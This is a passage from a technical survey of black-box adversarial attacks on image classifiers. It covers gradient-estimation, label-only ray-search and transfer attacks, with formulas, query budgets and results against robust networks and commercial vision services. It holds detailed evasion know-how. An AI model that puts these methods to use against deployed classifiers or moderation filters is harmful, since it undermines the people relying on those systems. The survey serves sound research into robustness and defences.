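Ilyas and colleagues adopted natural evolution strategies (NES), a method that considers the average score over a cloud of random points around the image. The gradient of this average can be estimated from the scores at the points themselves. With the points in pairs on opposite sides of the image, the estimate for the target class t is

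ĝ = (1 / 2nσ) · Σᵢ [Fₜ(x + σuᵢ) − Fₜ(x − σuᵢ)]·uᵢ.

The n vectors uᵢ are drawn at random from a normal distribution, and σ = 0.001 sets how widely the samples spread around the image. The attack then moves every pixel value by a fixed step in the direction given by the sign of its estimated gradient, and cuts back any change larger than the ℓ∞ limit.

In the targeted test described earlier, with all scores visible and a limit of 0.05, the median attack took 11,550 queries. Ilyas and colleagues used 50 queries for each gradient estimate, so the median attack took 231 steps, each based on 25 random directions. On average, 25 directions can capture only about one ten-thousandth of the gradient's squared length, so the attack relies on many very rough steps. Ilyas and colleagues estimated that NES needs two to three orders of magnitude fewer queries than earlier gradient estimation. They did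 not compare it directly with ZOO because the two attacks used different distance measures.

In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) used SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation), a method from 1992, to test defences reliably. They did not try to save queries. SPSA works like NES, except that every entry of a random direction is +1 or −1, as in the last two rows of the example.

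Uesato and colleagues ran SPSA, NES and ZOO on the same 100 ImageNet images, using a ResNet-50 network and a very small ℓ∞ limit of 2 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. The network's normal accuracy was 75%. With 256 difference estimates per step, accuracy fell to 29% under SPSA and 30% under NES, but only to 72% under ZOO. With 2,048 estimates, it fell to 2%, 2% and 43% respectively. The gap is partly because ZOO ran without two query-saving techniques, importance sampling and searching at reduced resolution. SPSA and NES performed nearly identically, which agrees with the finding in *A note on hyperparameters in black-box adversarial examples* (2018) that the choice of distribution for the random directions matters little. Uesato and colleagues don't give an average number of queries for ImageNet, but on CIFAR-10 SPSA cut a network's accuracy from 94.5% to below 5% after 2,048 queries.

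SPSA also showed that some defences had only hidden the gradient. One defence compressed images as JPEGs before classifying them, a step with no useful gradient. Its accuracy was 15% against transferred examples and zero against SPSA. Another, PixelDefend, used a model of natural images to clean up each input, and SPSA reduced its accuracy from 75% to 10%. SPSA was slightly less effective than white-box gradient steps against a network trained on adversarial examples, whose accuracy was 51% under SPSA and 47% under the white-box attack. Uesato and colleagues conclude that this kind of training gives real protection, because SPSA doesn't need the gradient and still found almost nothing that the white-box attack had missed.

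### AutoZOOM: rough steps in a small space

Tu, Ting and colleagues (2018), in *AutoZOOM*, combined random directions with ZOO's idea of searching for a small perturbation. In each round their attack queries the current image and one other point, and estimates the gradient as

g = b · (f(x + βu) − f(x)) / β · u,

where u is a random direction of length 1, β is a small distance and b is a scaling factor. Once the attack has found an adversarial example, it can average several such estimates per round to reduce the change more accurately. In their tests, the benefit levelled off at four.

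AutoZOOM enlarges the small perturbation either by ordinary image resizing or with an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images. The attacker has to train the autoencoder beforehand on other images, but this requires no queries to the target.

In CIFAR-10 tests that gave every attack the same initial weight on misclassification, ZOO averaged 10,015 queries before its first targeted success. AutoZOOM averaged 624 with resizing and 259 with the autoencoder. On ImageNet, the two versions of AutoZOOM needed almost the same number of queries, less than 1% of ZOO's.

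All the attacks in this comparison searched a space of the same reduced size, so most of the reduction in queries on ImageNet must come from the random directions. In each round, ZOO uses 256 queries to adjust 128 numbers, while AutoZOOM uses two to adjust every number in the reduced space. Since the size of Adam's steps depends little on the size of a slope, each AutoZOOM round can change the image much more. The reduced space is still necessary, because without it AutoZOOM did not succeed on ImageNet within 200,000 queries.

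### Bandits: knowing something about the gradient in advance

In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) proved that the NES gradient estimate is almost the same as the least-squares estimate, which is the best available if the attacker knows nothing about the gradient beforehand and makes far fewer queries than the image has pixel values. Any large improvement on NES would therefore have to come from prior knowledge.

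*Prior Convictions: Black-Box Adversarial Attacks with Bandits and Priors* describes two patterns that help an attacker estimate the gradient. The gradient changes slowly during an attack, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9 between one step and the next (1 would mean the same direction). Neighbouring pixels also tend to have similar gradient values, so the attacker can estimate one value for a whole square tile.

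Their attack, Bandits, keeps a running guess v of the gradient. In each round it chooses a random direction u and queries the image at two points, one shifted along v + δu and the other along v − δu. The difference in loss shows whether moving the guess toward u would bring it closer to the true gradient. The attack then updates v and moves the image along it. It stores one value of v per tile to use the similarity of neighbouring pixels. The name comes from bandit problems, in which a player learns only the outcome of the option chosen.

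In untargeted ℓ∞ attacks on 10,000 ImageNet images, with at most 10,000 queries each, NES failed on 22.2%. Carrying over the guess reduced this to 11.6%, and also adding tiles reduced it to 4.6%. Under an ℓ2 limit, the corresponding failure rates were 34.4%, 30.4% and 15.5%, so tiles accounted for most of the improvement there. Moon and colleagues later got similar ℓ∞ results for NES and Bandits.

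### SignHunter: plus or minus

Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry also tested how accurate a gradient estimate has to be. They gave a random 20% of the gradient's coordinates the correct sign and chose the other signs at random. One step of the fast gradient sign method using these signs, with ε = 0.05, still fooled the network on more than 60% of images.

*There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, 2019) therefore estimated only the signs of the slopes. Its attack, SignHunter, adds +ε or −ε to every number in the image according to a first guess and queries the result. It then flips all the signs, then those in one half of the image, then the other half, then each quarter, and so on. It keeps a flip unless the classifier's loss falls. If all the slopes have the same size and the first guess is right in one half and wrong in the other, three queries are enough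 to find every sign. Testing the numbers one by one would take n + 1 queries for an image with n numbers.

Every query also tests a possible adversarial example with the full permitted change, so SignHunter resembles the random searches described in the previous section. Against an ordinary digit classifier with ε = 0.3, it succeeded on every image with an average of 12 queries. It was less effective under an ℓ2 limit because it changes every pixel value by the same amount, so it cannot concentrate the change on a few pixels. In the ℓ2 test on ImageNet, Bandits needed fewer queries than SignHunter at success rates above about 35%.

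Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly also attacked networks trained on adversarial examples. In a public CIFAR-10 challenge, the earlier entries relied on transfer and never queried the target, and the strongest of them reduced the network's accuracy to 63.39%. SignHunter reduced it to 47.16%, close to the best white-box result of 44.71%, with an average of 569 queries per successful attack. Resistance to transfer also gives little protection against an attacker who can see scores. An ImageNet network trained specifically to resist transferred examples had an error rate of 33.4% under the strongest transfer attack reported for it, but 90.75% after 1,000 queries of SignHunter.

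### Comparing the query counts

These results all come from Inception v3:

| Attack | Test | Success rate | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | targeted, 50 images | 76% | 2,226,405 (mean) |
| AutoZOOM, resizing | targeted, 50 images | 100% | 14,229 (mean) |
| AutoZOOM, autoencoder | targeted, 50 images | 100% | 13,525 (mean) |
| NES | targeted, 1,000 images | 99.2% | 11,550 (median) |
| NES | untargeted, 10,000 images | 77.8% | 1,735 (mean) |
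| Bandits, both kinds of prior knowledge | untargeted, 10,000 images | 95.4% | 1,117 (mean) |

The fall from more than two million queries to about a thousand exaggerates the progress, because the later tests used the easier, untargeted goal. Only attacks in the same test can be compared directly. Tu and colleagues found that AutoZOOM with resizing needed about 1/156 as many queries as ZOO, although its first adversarial examples had about three times ZOO's average ℓ2 change per pixel. Bandits needed an average of 703 queries on the images where NES succeeded, compared with 1,735 for NES.

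The means in the table again cover only successful attacks. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly also calculate an average that counts each failure as 10,000 queries, the limit per attack. In the untargeted test, this average is about 3,570 queries per image for NES and 1,530 for Bandits. The same calculation for the earlier comparison by Andriushchenko and colleagues gives about 1,260 queries for Bandits and 570 for SignHunter on Inception v3.

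### When scores are hidden or rounded

None of these attacks needs the full list of scores. ZOO uses the target class's score and the highest other score. The untargeted attacks by Bhagoji and colleagues need the scores of the two most likely classes, and targeted NES needs only the target's score. But the scores an attack uses must be available at every step and change when the image changes slightly.

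These attacks fail against a service that returns only labels or only the top few scores. Ilyas and colleagues designed a separate variant of NES for each case.

Rounding causes a similar problem. In the two-number example, ZOO's test change of 0.0001 to the first number gives losses of 1.0003 and 0.9997. The scores behind these losses would typically differ by about 0.0001, so a service that rounds to two decimals would return the same scores for both queries, and the attacker would estimate a slope of 0 instead of 3. If the two queries fell on opposite sides of a rounding threshold, so that the service returned 0.66 for "dog" on one and 0.67 on the other, the estimate would jump to about 75. Rounding can also turn a very small score into zero, which has no finite logarithm. The initial score for "grand piano" in the bagel attack was 0.000006, which rounds to zero at four decimals.

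The input can also be too coarse. An ordinary 8-bit image file stores colour values in steps of about 0.004, so a change of 0.0001 would vanish when the attacker saved the file.

A larger test change makes the difference in scores easier to measure, but the estimate then covers a wider region and may not match the slope at the image itself. On handwritten digits, Bhagoji and colleagues found that test changes between 0.0001 and 0.01 worked about equally well with their log-score loss, but success fell with smaller changes because the differences became too small to measure well. SignHunter should tolerate rounding better than ZOO because it tests changes of the full size ε, although Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly did not test it with rounded scores.

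A defender can also add noise to the scores, as *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization* (2019) proposes. *A Survey of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Computer Vision Models* (2019) notes that altering the output probabilities can make gradient-estimation attacks less effective. The attacker divides by a small h, which magnifies the noise. With h = 0.0001, an error of 0.001 in the difference between two losses changes the estimated slope by 5, more than the true slope of 3 in the example. If the noise is independent from query to query, the attacker can repeat each query and average the answers, but cutting the noise to a tenth takes a hundred times as many queries.

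## Image experiments that use only the predicted label, 2017 to 2020

A small change to an image can flip its predicted label only near the decision boundary. Elsewhere, an attacker who sees only the label cannot estimate a slope or tell whether a change helps. Most label-only attacks on images therefore start from an image that already gets a label the attacker wants, such as random noise or, in a targeted attack, a photograph of the target class.

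The attacker starts with an image that already gets the wrong label, finds the decision boundary between it and the original, then moves along that boundary toward the original while keeping the wrong label. Because the attack has an adversarial example from the start, researchers usually report the example's distance from the original after a given number of queries, or the share of images for which that distance is below a limit.

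### The Boundary Attack

The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues is a random walk. Each step works as follows:

1. Draw a random direction and scale it to a small fraction δ of the current distance from the original.
2. Take this step sideways, so that the distance from the original stays the same, and query the result.
3. If the label is still wrong, move toward the original by a small fraction ε of the distance and query again.
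4. If the label is still wrong, keep the new image. Otherwise, return to the previous one.

With ε at 1%, a hundred successful steps would reduce a distance of 10 to 3.7.

The attack adjusts both fractions as it runs. Where the boundary is nearly flat, about half of all sideways steps should keep the wrong label. If far fewer do, the steps are too long for the boundary to look flat, so the attack reduces δ. It also reduces ε when too many moves toward the original fail, which happens more often as the image gets closer. The attack has converged when ε approaches zero.

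Brendel and colleagues tested untargeted attacks on 1,000 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and on 250 from ImageNet. They squared each ℓ2 distance, divided it by the number of values in the image and took the median. DeepFool, in the last column, is a white-box attack that repeatedly treats the boundaries around an image as flat and moves toward the nearest one:

| Images and network | Boundary Attack | Carlini and Wagner | DeepFool |
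|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.0036 | 0.0022 | 0.0043 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| ImageNet, VGG-19 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.75 × 10⁻⁷ |
| ImageNet, Inception v3 | 0.65 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.76 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.52 × 10⁻⁷ |

The Boundary Attack found smaller changes than Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack in four of the five tests. But Brendel's group ran the white-box attack with a single value of c, its weight on misclassification, as Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018) point out in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*. When Cheng's group tuned c for each image, the white-box attack found smaller changes than the Boundary Attack on all three collections.

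The random walk also needs many queries. Against ResNet-50, it averaged 1.2 million per image over 20 images, while DeepFool needed about 7 predictions and 37 gradients. Many of the random walk's queries only refine a change that is already hard to see. In one targeted attack that started from a picture of a Dalmatian, people could clearly recognize the tiger cat from the original photograph after about 10,000 queries, while the network still classified the image as a Dalmatian.

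Hiding the gradient doesn't stop an attack that uses only the predicted label. Defensive distillation trains a network with a softmax that divides the logits by a constant T, then removes the division after training. This makes the logits going into the softmax T times larger, so nearly every output becomes 0 or 1 and the gradient of the usual loss vanishes. The fast gradient sign method failed against distilled networks. For the Boundary Attack, distillation raised the squared distance between the original and adversarial images only from 0.0036 to 0.0042 on digits and from 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 increase corresponds to a distance about 1.5 times as long.

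### Ilyas and colleagues turn labels back into scores

Ilyas and colleagues kept NES, their method for estimating gradients from scores, and looked for a substitute for the missing scores. They first dealt with services that return only the top k scores. Their attack starts from a picture of the target class and alternates between two steps. It shrinks the permitted ℓ∞ distance from the original image as far as it can while keeping the target among the top k classes, then uses NES to raise the target's score within that distance. If a step would push the target out of the top k, the attack tries a shorter one.

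For services that return no scores, they built a substitute from the position of the target class t in the list of labels:

R(x) = k − rank(t | x).

They averaged R over n copies of the image with a little random noise added:

Ŝ(x) = (1/n) · Σᵢ R(x + μδᵢ),

where each δᵢ contains random numbers between −1 and 1, and μ = 0.001 sets the strength of the noise. When the service returns a single label, Ŝ depends only on the share of copies that receive the target label. Suppose 30 of 50 noisy copies are "fox", and after a small move 35 are. The image itself is "fox" both times, but it has moved further from the boundary. The attack then treats Ŝ as if it were the target's score.

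The copies account for most of the attack's queries. Ilyas and colleagues used 50 copies for each value of Ŝ and 50 values for each gradient estimate, so each estimate took 2,500 queries instead of 50. In the targeted test described at the start, hiding the top class's score multiplied the median number of queries by 54, so both attacks must have taken roughly the same number of steps. The substitute score works only near the boundary, because further away all 50 copies receive the same label.

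### OPT searches for the best direction

Cheng, Le and colleagues changed what the attacker minimizes. Their attack, OPT, considers rays that start at the original image x₀ and asks how far along each ray the label first changes:

g(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 for which f(x₀ + λ·θ/‖θ‖) ≠ y₀.

Here f returns the label, y₀ is the true class and θ is the direction of the ray. In a targeted attack, the condition is instead that the label equals the target class. The distance g(θ) usually changes gradually as the ray turns, even though the label jumps from one class to another. For example, if an image consists of two numbers and lies at a distance of 1 from a flat boundary whose normal (the direction perpendicular to it) is (0.6, 0.8), the ray along (1, 0) meets the boundary at 1/0.6 = 1.67, the ray along (0, 1) at 1/0.8 = 1.25, and the ray along the normal at 1. The attacker can find these distances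 using labels alone and then turn the ray toward directions where the distance is smaller.

For the first ray, OPT moves outward in small steps until the label changes and then locates the boundary by binary search. Later rays differ only slightly from earlier ones, so it starts from the last known distance and lengthens or shortens it by 1% at a time until it has the boundary between two points. It estimates the slope of g as

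ĝ = (g(θ + βu) − g(θ)) / β · u,

where u is a random direction and β is small. It averages 20 such estimates and turns the ray against the result.

Cheng, Le and colleagues proved the first convergence guarantee for a label-only attack of this kind. If the slope of g changes at a limited rate and the binary searches are accurate enough, the number of steps needed to reduce the average squared slope to δ² grows in proportion to d/δ², where d is the number of values in the image. The attack then reaches a direction from which small turns no longer help much, but a very different direction might still be better.

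They compared OPT with the Boundary Attack on 100 images from each dataset. Against ResNet-50, untargeted OPT reached an average ℓ2 distance of 3.11 after 237,342 queries, and the Boundary Attack reached 3.77 after 260,797. The tuned white-box attack reached 1.94. On CIFAR-10, OPT reached 0.145 after 133,662 queries, and the Boundary Attack reached 0.150 after 220,144. In targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, however, the Boundary Attack reached a slightly smaller distance than OPT, 0.221 against 0.237, after about 141,000 queries each.

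OPT also works on models that have no gradient. Cheng, Le and colleagues attacked a 98% accurate digit classifier built from gradient-boosted decision trees. After about 5,000 queries per image, the average change to an image was 0.61.

### HopSkipJump averages plus and minus signs

The Boundary Attack learns little from a sideways step that fails, because it simply discards it. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, used the failures too. At a point x on the boundary, their attack queries B nearby points in random directions u_b and calculates

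v = (1/B) · Σ_b φ(x + δu_b)·u_b,

where φ is +1 if the label is wrong (or, in a targeted attack, is the target) and −1 otherwise. Directions that lead into the mislabelled region count as they are, and the others count in reverse.

In the two-number example, the mislabelled region lies in the direction of the normal, (0.6, 0.8). Suppose the attacker tests the four axis directions from a point on the boundary:

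| Direction u | φ | φ·u |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | +1 | (1, 0) |
| (−1, 0) | −1 | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | +1 | (0, 1) |
| (0, −1) | −1 | (0, 1) |

The average from the four queries, which returned only labels, is (0.5, 0.5). It doesn't show that the second number matters more than the first, but its cosine with the true normal is (0.6 + 0.8)/√2 = 0.99, so it points in almost the right direction.

One iteration of HopSkipJump has four steps:

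1. Use binary search between the current image and the original to find the boundary.
2. Estimate the direction v there. The first estimate uses 100 queries and later ones use more.
3. Move along v, deeper into the mislabelled region. In iteration t, the first step to try is the distance from the original divided by √t, and the attack halves it until the label is wrong.
4. Return to step 1, which brings the image back to the boundary at a point that is usually closer to the original.

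The binary search never stops exactly on the boundary, so one sign tends to be more common than the other. HopSkipJump corrects for this by subtracting the average of φ from each value. If 70 of 100 directions give +1, the average is 0.4, so the positive directions get a weight of 0.6 and the negative ones −1.4. For ℓ∞ distance, the attack uses only the signs of the entries of v.

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright proved that the direction of the expected value of v approaches that of the gradient as δ shrinks to zero. They also proved that the iteration converges to a point where the line from the original image meets the boundary at right angles. The closest adversarial example has this property, but more distant ones can have it too. The convergence proof assumes two classes and uses the true gradient instead of the estimate, and the step size they use in practice is just outside the range the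 proof covers.

They gave all the attacks the same starting procedure and measured the median ℓ2 distance on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and 100 ImageNet images, with ResNet networks for both:

| Test | Queries | Boundary Attack | OPT | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 1,000 | 2.78 | 2.07 | 0.56 |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 20,000 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | 1,000 | 36.86 | 33.60 | 9.75 |
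| ImageNet, untargeted | 5,000 | 31.95 | 13.91 | 2.30 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | 20,000 | 2.71 | 5.26 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet, targeted | 20,000 | 40.92 | 53.78 | 10.95 |

HopSkipJump did best at every query budget. OPT did better than the Boundary Attack on ImageNet at 5,000 queries but worse at 20,000, so the advantage Cheng's group found for OPT at much larger budgets does not always hold.

Targeted attacks on large photographs remained difficult. Carlini and Wagner's attack reached an average targeted distance of 0.96 on ImageNet, and HopSkipJump did not match it within 25,000 queries. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright suspect that starting from an arbitrary picture of the target class can trap the attack in a poor part of the boundary.

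The HopSkipJump paper also tested defences on handwritten digits, with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3. The attack fooled a distilled network on 86% of images after 1,000 queries. Against a network trained on adversarial examples, it succeeded on only 11.0% after 50,000 queries, and a white-box attack succeeded on 7.4%, so this training gave real protection. The paper mentions two defences aimed specifically at label-only attacks. A service could limit queries near the decision boundary, or it could answer "unknown" when its confidence is low, which would widen the boundary into a band.

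### Sign-OPT replaces a binary search with one query

OPT needs tens of queries for each value of g. Cheng, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Sign-OPT*, noticed that one query is enough to find out whether a new ray is better than the current one. The attacker turns the ray slightly and queries the point at the old distance:

sign(g(θ + εu) − g(θ)) = +1 if f(x₀ + g(θ)·(θ + εu)/‖θ + εu‖) = y₀, and −1 otherwise.

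In the example, the ray along (1, 0) meets the boundary at a distance of 1.67. If the attacker turns the ray slightly toward (0, 1) and queries the point at the same distance, the label is wrong, so the new ray must cross the boundary at a shorter distance.

Sign-OPT multiplies each random direction by its sign, adds up the results, and turns the ray away from the sum. The formula resembles HopSkipJump's, except that HopSkipJump uses the random directions to shift a point on the boundary instead of turning a ray from the original image. Each update uses 200 sign queries, plus the queries needed to choose the step size and measure the new distance.

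Cheng, Singh and colleagues proved a bound of order √(d/T) + d/√Q on the expected slope for T updates with Q sign queries each. The first term shrinks as the attack continues, but the second shrinks only if Q grows. With Q fixed at 200, as in their experiments, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the slope approaches zero.

They ran untargeted attacks on 100 images from each collection. Each cell gives the typical ℓ2 distance (an average according to the table in their paper, a median according to the text) and the share of images below a limit, which was 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3.0 for ImageNet:

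| Attack | CIFAR-10, 4,000 queries | CIFAR-10, 12,000 queries | ResNet-50, 30,000 queries | ResNet-50, 160,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 3.12, 2.3% | 0.78, 29.2% | 17.40, 16.6% | 4.62, 41.6% |
| OPT | 0.77, 37% | 0.33, 61% | 16.77, 14% | 4.27, 34% |
| Sign-OPT | 0.26, 73% | 0.13, 95% | 2.99, 50% | 1.21, 90% |

With enough queries, Sign-OPT found smaller changes against ResNet-50 than Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack, which reached 1.51. Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump needed similar numbers of queries on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, though HopSkipJump was slightly faster at first and Sign-OPT sometimes ended closer to the original image.

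The distances in this table are not comparable with those in the HopSkipJump paper by Chen, Jordan and Wainwright. Both groups ran the Boundary Attack on a 50-layer ResNet, but it reached a distance of 17.40 after 30,000 queries here and 2.71 after 20,000 in the HopSkipJump paper. The groups used different images and may also have scaled the pixel values or chosen the starting points differently.

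### QEBA and GeoDA search fewer directions

Random directions are far less informative in a real photograph than in the two-number example. In *QEBA*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2020) calculated how well HopSkipJump's estimate matches the true gradient. If the attacker draws B directions at right angles to one another from a space of n dimensions, the expected cosine for very small test changes is

c·ρ·√(B/n),

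where c is about 0.8 when n is large and ρ is the share of the gradient's length that lies in that space. A 224×224 colour image has 150,528 values, so 100 random directions from the full space give a cosine of only 0.02.

QEBA draws its directions from a smaller space instead. Li, Xu and colleagues tried low-resolution patterns enlarged to full size, low-frequency waves, and the directions in which the gradients of other, fully accessible models vary most. A smaller space helps only if it contains enough of the gradient. In their experiments, a space with a sixteenth of the dimensions could contain half the gradient's length. By the formula, this doubles the expected cosine to 0.04, though they give about 0.06. A random space of the same size would contain only a quarter of the length, which would leave the expected cosine unchanged. In tests on 50 pairs of images from each of two collections,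 they report that all three versions found smaller changes than HopSkipJump with fewer queries.

*GeoDA* (Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2020) relies on earlier findings that the boundaries of deep networks are nearly flat close to natural images. If a boundary is flat, the shortest way to it is along its normal. GeoDA estimates the normal by averaging random directions, each with a plus or minus sign, as HopSkipJump does, but then returns to the original image and follows a ray in the estimated direction until the label changes. It repeats the process from the new boundary point, because real boundaries curve a little. In the two-number example, the estimate (0.5, 0.5) leads to the boundary at a distance of 1.01, 1% more than the minimum. If the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true normal were 0.02, the ray would be 50 times as long as necessary, so GeoDA also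 benefits from drawing its directions from low-frequency waves. If the attacker has another model, GeoDA can favour the direction of that model's normal.

### RayS needs no gradient estimate

The Boundary Attack, OPT and Sign-OPT mainly minimize ℓ2 distance, while HopSkipJump has versions for both ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Chen and Gu (2020) designed *RayS* specifically for ℓ∞. Like the score-based search of Moon and colleagues, it changes every pixel value by the same amount, up or down, so the attacker only has to choose the signs and search for the smallest amount that changes the label.

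RayS starts with a direction whose signs are all plus and finds the distance to the boundary along it. It then flips the signs in one block of the image at a time, first the whole image, then each half, each quarter and so on. Suppose the best direction so far needs a change of 0.08. After flipping a block, RayS queries the image changed by 0.08 in the new direction. If the label is still correct, it rejects the flip after that one query. If the label is wrong, a binary search finds the new, smaller distance. Sign-OPT makes a similar check but uses the result to estimate a slope. Chen and Gu proved that, given enough queries, a version that flips one sign at a time ends at a direction that no single flip can improve.

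They compared untargeted attacks on 1,000 correctly classified images per network, with at most 10,000 queries per image. The ℓ∞ limit was 0.031 for CIFAR-10 and 0.05 for ImageNet. Each cell gives the success rate and the average number of queries in successful attacks:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 31.0%, 2,253 | 14.2%, 1,345 | 21.9%, 2,376 |
| Sign-OPT | 60.1%, 2,601 | 36.0%, 3,104 | 39.9%, 2,625 |
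| HopSkipJump | 99.7%, 1,022 | 19.9%, 750 | 23.7%, 652 |
| RayS | 99.8%, 793 | 99.8%, 574 | 98.9%, 748 |

HopSkipJump's low averages on ImageNet come from the easiest fifth or quarter of the images. Its success rate there is also hard to reconcile with its designers' tests on a 50-layer ResNet, where the median ℓ∞ distance was 0.017 after 5,000 queries. More than half the images in those tests were therefore well within the limit of 0.05, but Chen and Gu report a success rate of 19.9% after twice as many queries. A different choice of images is unlikely to explain such a gap, and RayS's real advantage on ImageNet is probably smaller than the table shows.

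Chen and Gu also attacked five CIFAR-10 networks whose training was meant to make them robust, with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.031 and up to 40,000 queries for RayS. The table gives the accuracy that remained after each attack, so lower figures mean a stronger attack. The last two columns are white-box attacks with 100 gradient steps. The first uses the ordinary training loss, which depends on the true class's score, and the second uses the gap between that score and the highest other one:

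| Training method | RayS | Square Attack | White-box, ordinary loss | White-box, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 54.0% | 52.7% | 50.6% | 51.5% |
| TRADES | 57.3% | 56.1% | 56.3% | 55.3% |
| Sensible adversarial training | 42.5% | 58.2% | 60.1% | 57.9% |
| Feature scattering | 44.5% | 55.3% | 70.4% | 54.8% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 46.9% | 69.0% | 75.3% | 68.9% |

RayS did almost as well against the first two networks as attacks that use scores or gradients. It did much better than those attacks against the other three, although it had the least information. Those three had appeared more robust than the first two on the standard tests of the time. Chen and Gu's explanation is that a loss can be a poor guide to how close an image is to being misclassified. For example, two images may have the same score for the true class, while only one has another class with a high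 score. RayS instead compares distances to the boundary, and the direction with the shorter distance is always better.

### Ray searches and the theory of 2012

OPT, Sign-OPT and RayS search along rays from the original input, as multi-line search did in 2012. RayS also rejects directions in the same way, by testing them at the best distance found so far. Convexity made this safe in 2012, but a neural network's classes need not be convex. A ray may enter and leave a small mislabelled region before it reaches the tested distance, and RayS then rejects a direction that contains a closer adversarial example. A binary search along the ray can miss such a region for the same reason.

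The 2012 lower bound for ℓ2 distance grows exponentially with the number of features, but it doesn't rule out these attacks on photographs because it applies only to algorithms that guarantee a near-minimal change for every convex detector. HopSkipJump doesn't guarantee this. Its median distance of 0.84 after 20,000 queries is small enough to be useful to an attacker, even if a distance of 0.1 was possible. Trained networks also seem to have boundaries smooth enough that the label in one direction helps predict the labels in nearby directions, unlike the worst-case detectors in the 2012 proof.

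The convergence proofs for the newer attacks are consistent with this bound. Those for OPT, Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump assume smoothness and guarantee at best a point that small adjustments cannot improve. Rahmati and colleagues proved that GeoDA converges to the smallest ℓ2 change, but only for boundaries of limited curvature, an assumption that Nelson and colleagues did not make.

### Improvements since 2020

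Later work has mostly refined the ray search. *ADBA* (2024) drops the binary search that RayS still runs after a successful check. It compares two directions by querying both at the same distance. If only one fools the model, that direction is better, so the attacker doesn't need to find exactly where either ray meets the boundary. In tests on six image classifiers, this change raised the success rate when queries were limited.

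*Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) presents a faster-converging ray search and a theoretical analysis of the speed-up. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) returns to substitute models, using information from them to guide the search, much as GeoDA can use the normal to another model's decision boundary.

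The basic procedure has changed little since the Boundary Attack. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) describes attacks without a substitute as having two stages. The attacker first finds any adversarial example, often by trying random noise or another image, and then uses labels to reduce the change. Researchers are also still working on targeted attacks, where HopSkipJump had the most difficulty. *GuidedRay* (2026) is a targeted label-only attack that uses diversity among candidate directions to guide its search.

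## Tests on commercial image services, 2016 to 2019

Most of the networks in the image experiments described so far ran on the researchers' own computers. From 2016, researchers also attacked commercial online image services, chiefly Clarifai and Google Cloud Vision. These tests are small, and they are hard to compare because each group chose its own images and definition of success.

### What a live service adds

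An attacker in a laboratory test usually knows every class the network can return. Google Cloud Vision returns labels from a set of thousands that, according to Ilyas and colleagues, Google did not publish, so the attacker may not know whether the set includes the intended target. Researchers also have to decide whether a new label is wrong or just another correct description of the picture.

A service may resize or compress an image before classifying it, which can erase a small perturbation. Li and colleagues found that JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, weakened adversarial examples to some extent. Some services also give coarse answers, such as Google's verbal ratings of unsafe images.

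Li and colleagues list the price of a thousand queries as $0.17 at Baidu, $0.27 at Alibaba, $1 at both Amazon's AWS and Microsoft's Azure, and $1.50 at Google. Free allowances, such as 5,000 queries a month at AWS, are small compared with the number of queries laboratory attacks use, and providers can limit how fast a customer sends queries. A provider can also replace its model without notice, so the model may change during an attack.

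Papernot and colleagues faced fewer of these complications with the hosted models they attacked, because they had supplied the training data and knew the labels. Ilyas and colleagues point out that Google, by contrast, trained Cloud Vision on its own images.

### Transfer from several networks to Clarifai

In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016), Liu, Chen and colleagues avoided most of these problems by crafting their images against networks trained on ImageNet, without querying the service, and relying on the attack to transfer.

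They first measured transfer between five such networks, using 100 photographs that all five classified correctly. Untargeted examples made on one network usually fooled the others, which classified only 5% to 39% of them correctly. Targeted examples almost never transferred. The other networks gave the intended label to at most 4% of them, and larger changes to the photographs did not raise that share.

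Liu and colleagues reasoned that an image that fools several networks at once is more likely to fool one more. For a target class t, their ensemble attack minimizes

−log(Σᵢ αᵢ·Fᵢ,ₜ(x′)) + λ·d(x, x′),

where Fᵢ,ₜ is network i's score for the target, the weights αᵢ add up to 1, and d measures the change to the image. They gave four networks equal weights and set λ to 0, so only the number and size of the steps limited the change.

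The formula uses the average score, so the loss can be low even when one network isn't fooled. If the four target scores are 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the average is 0.7 and the loss is only 0.36. In the experiments, each network in an ensemble gave the target label to between 63% and 99% of the images. The fifth network, which was not used in the attack, gave the target label to between 11% and 46%, depending on which network the researchers held back. In the untargeted version, the held-back network classified at most 6% of the images correctly, even though the changes were smaller than in the attacks on a single network.

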